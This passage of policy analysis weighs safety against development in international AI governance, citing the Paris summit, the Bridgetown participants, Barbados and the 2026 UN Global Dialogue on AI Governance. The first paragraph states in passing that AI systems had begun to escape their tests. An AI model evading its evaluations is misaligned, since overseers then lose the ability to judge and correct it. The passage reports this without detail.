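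These requests make it doubtful that safety lost ground in Paris because poor countries wanted development instead. The campaigners blamed economic interests, and the Bridgetown participants asked for both safety and development. If attention to one necessarily displaced attention to the other, the two should not have risen in the same year. Safety more likely returned because AI systems had begun to escape their tests, which made the danger harder for governments to dismiss.

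But on these agendas, development mostly means access to AI. The World Bank also classifies Barbados as a high-income country, so its prime minister's priorities may differ from those of Congo or Niger. If aid agencies pay for chips out of a fixed budget, they may have less to spend on clinics or bed nets, even though all of these count as development.

Officials' time may be even scarcer. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, 111 of the countries present had never taken part in international talks on AI. A large foreign ministry can hire a team for such talks, but in a small one the official who discusses AI in Geneva may also negotiate with the Global Fund.
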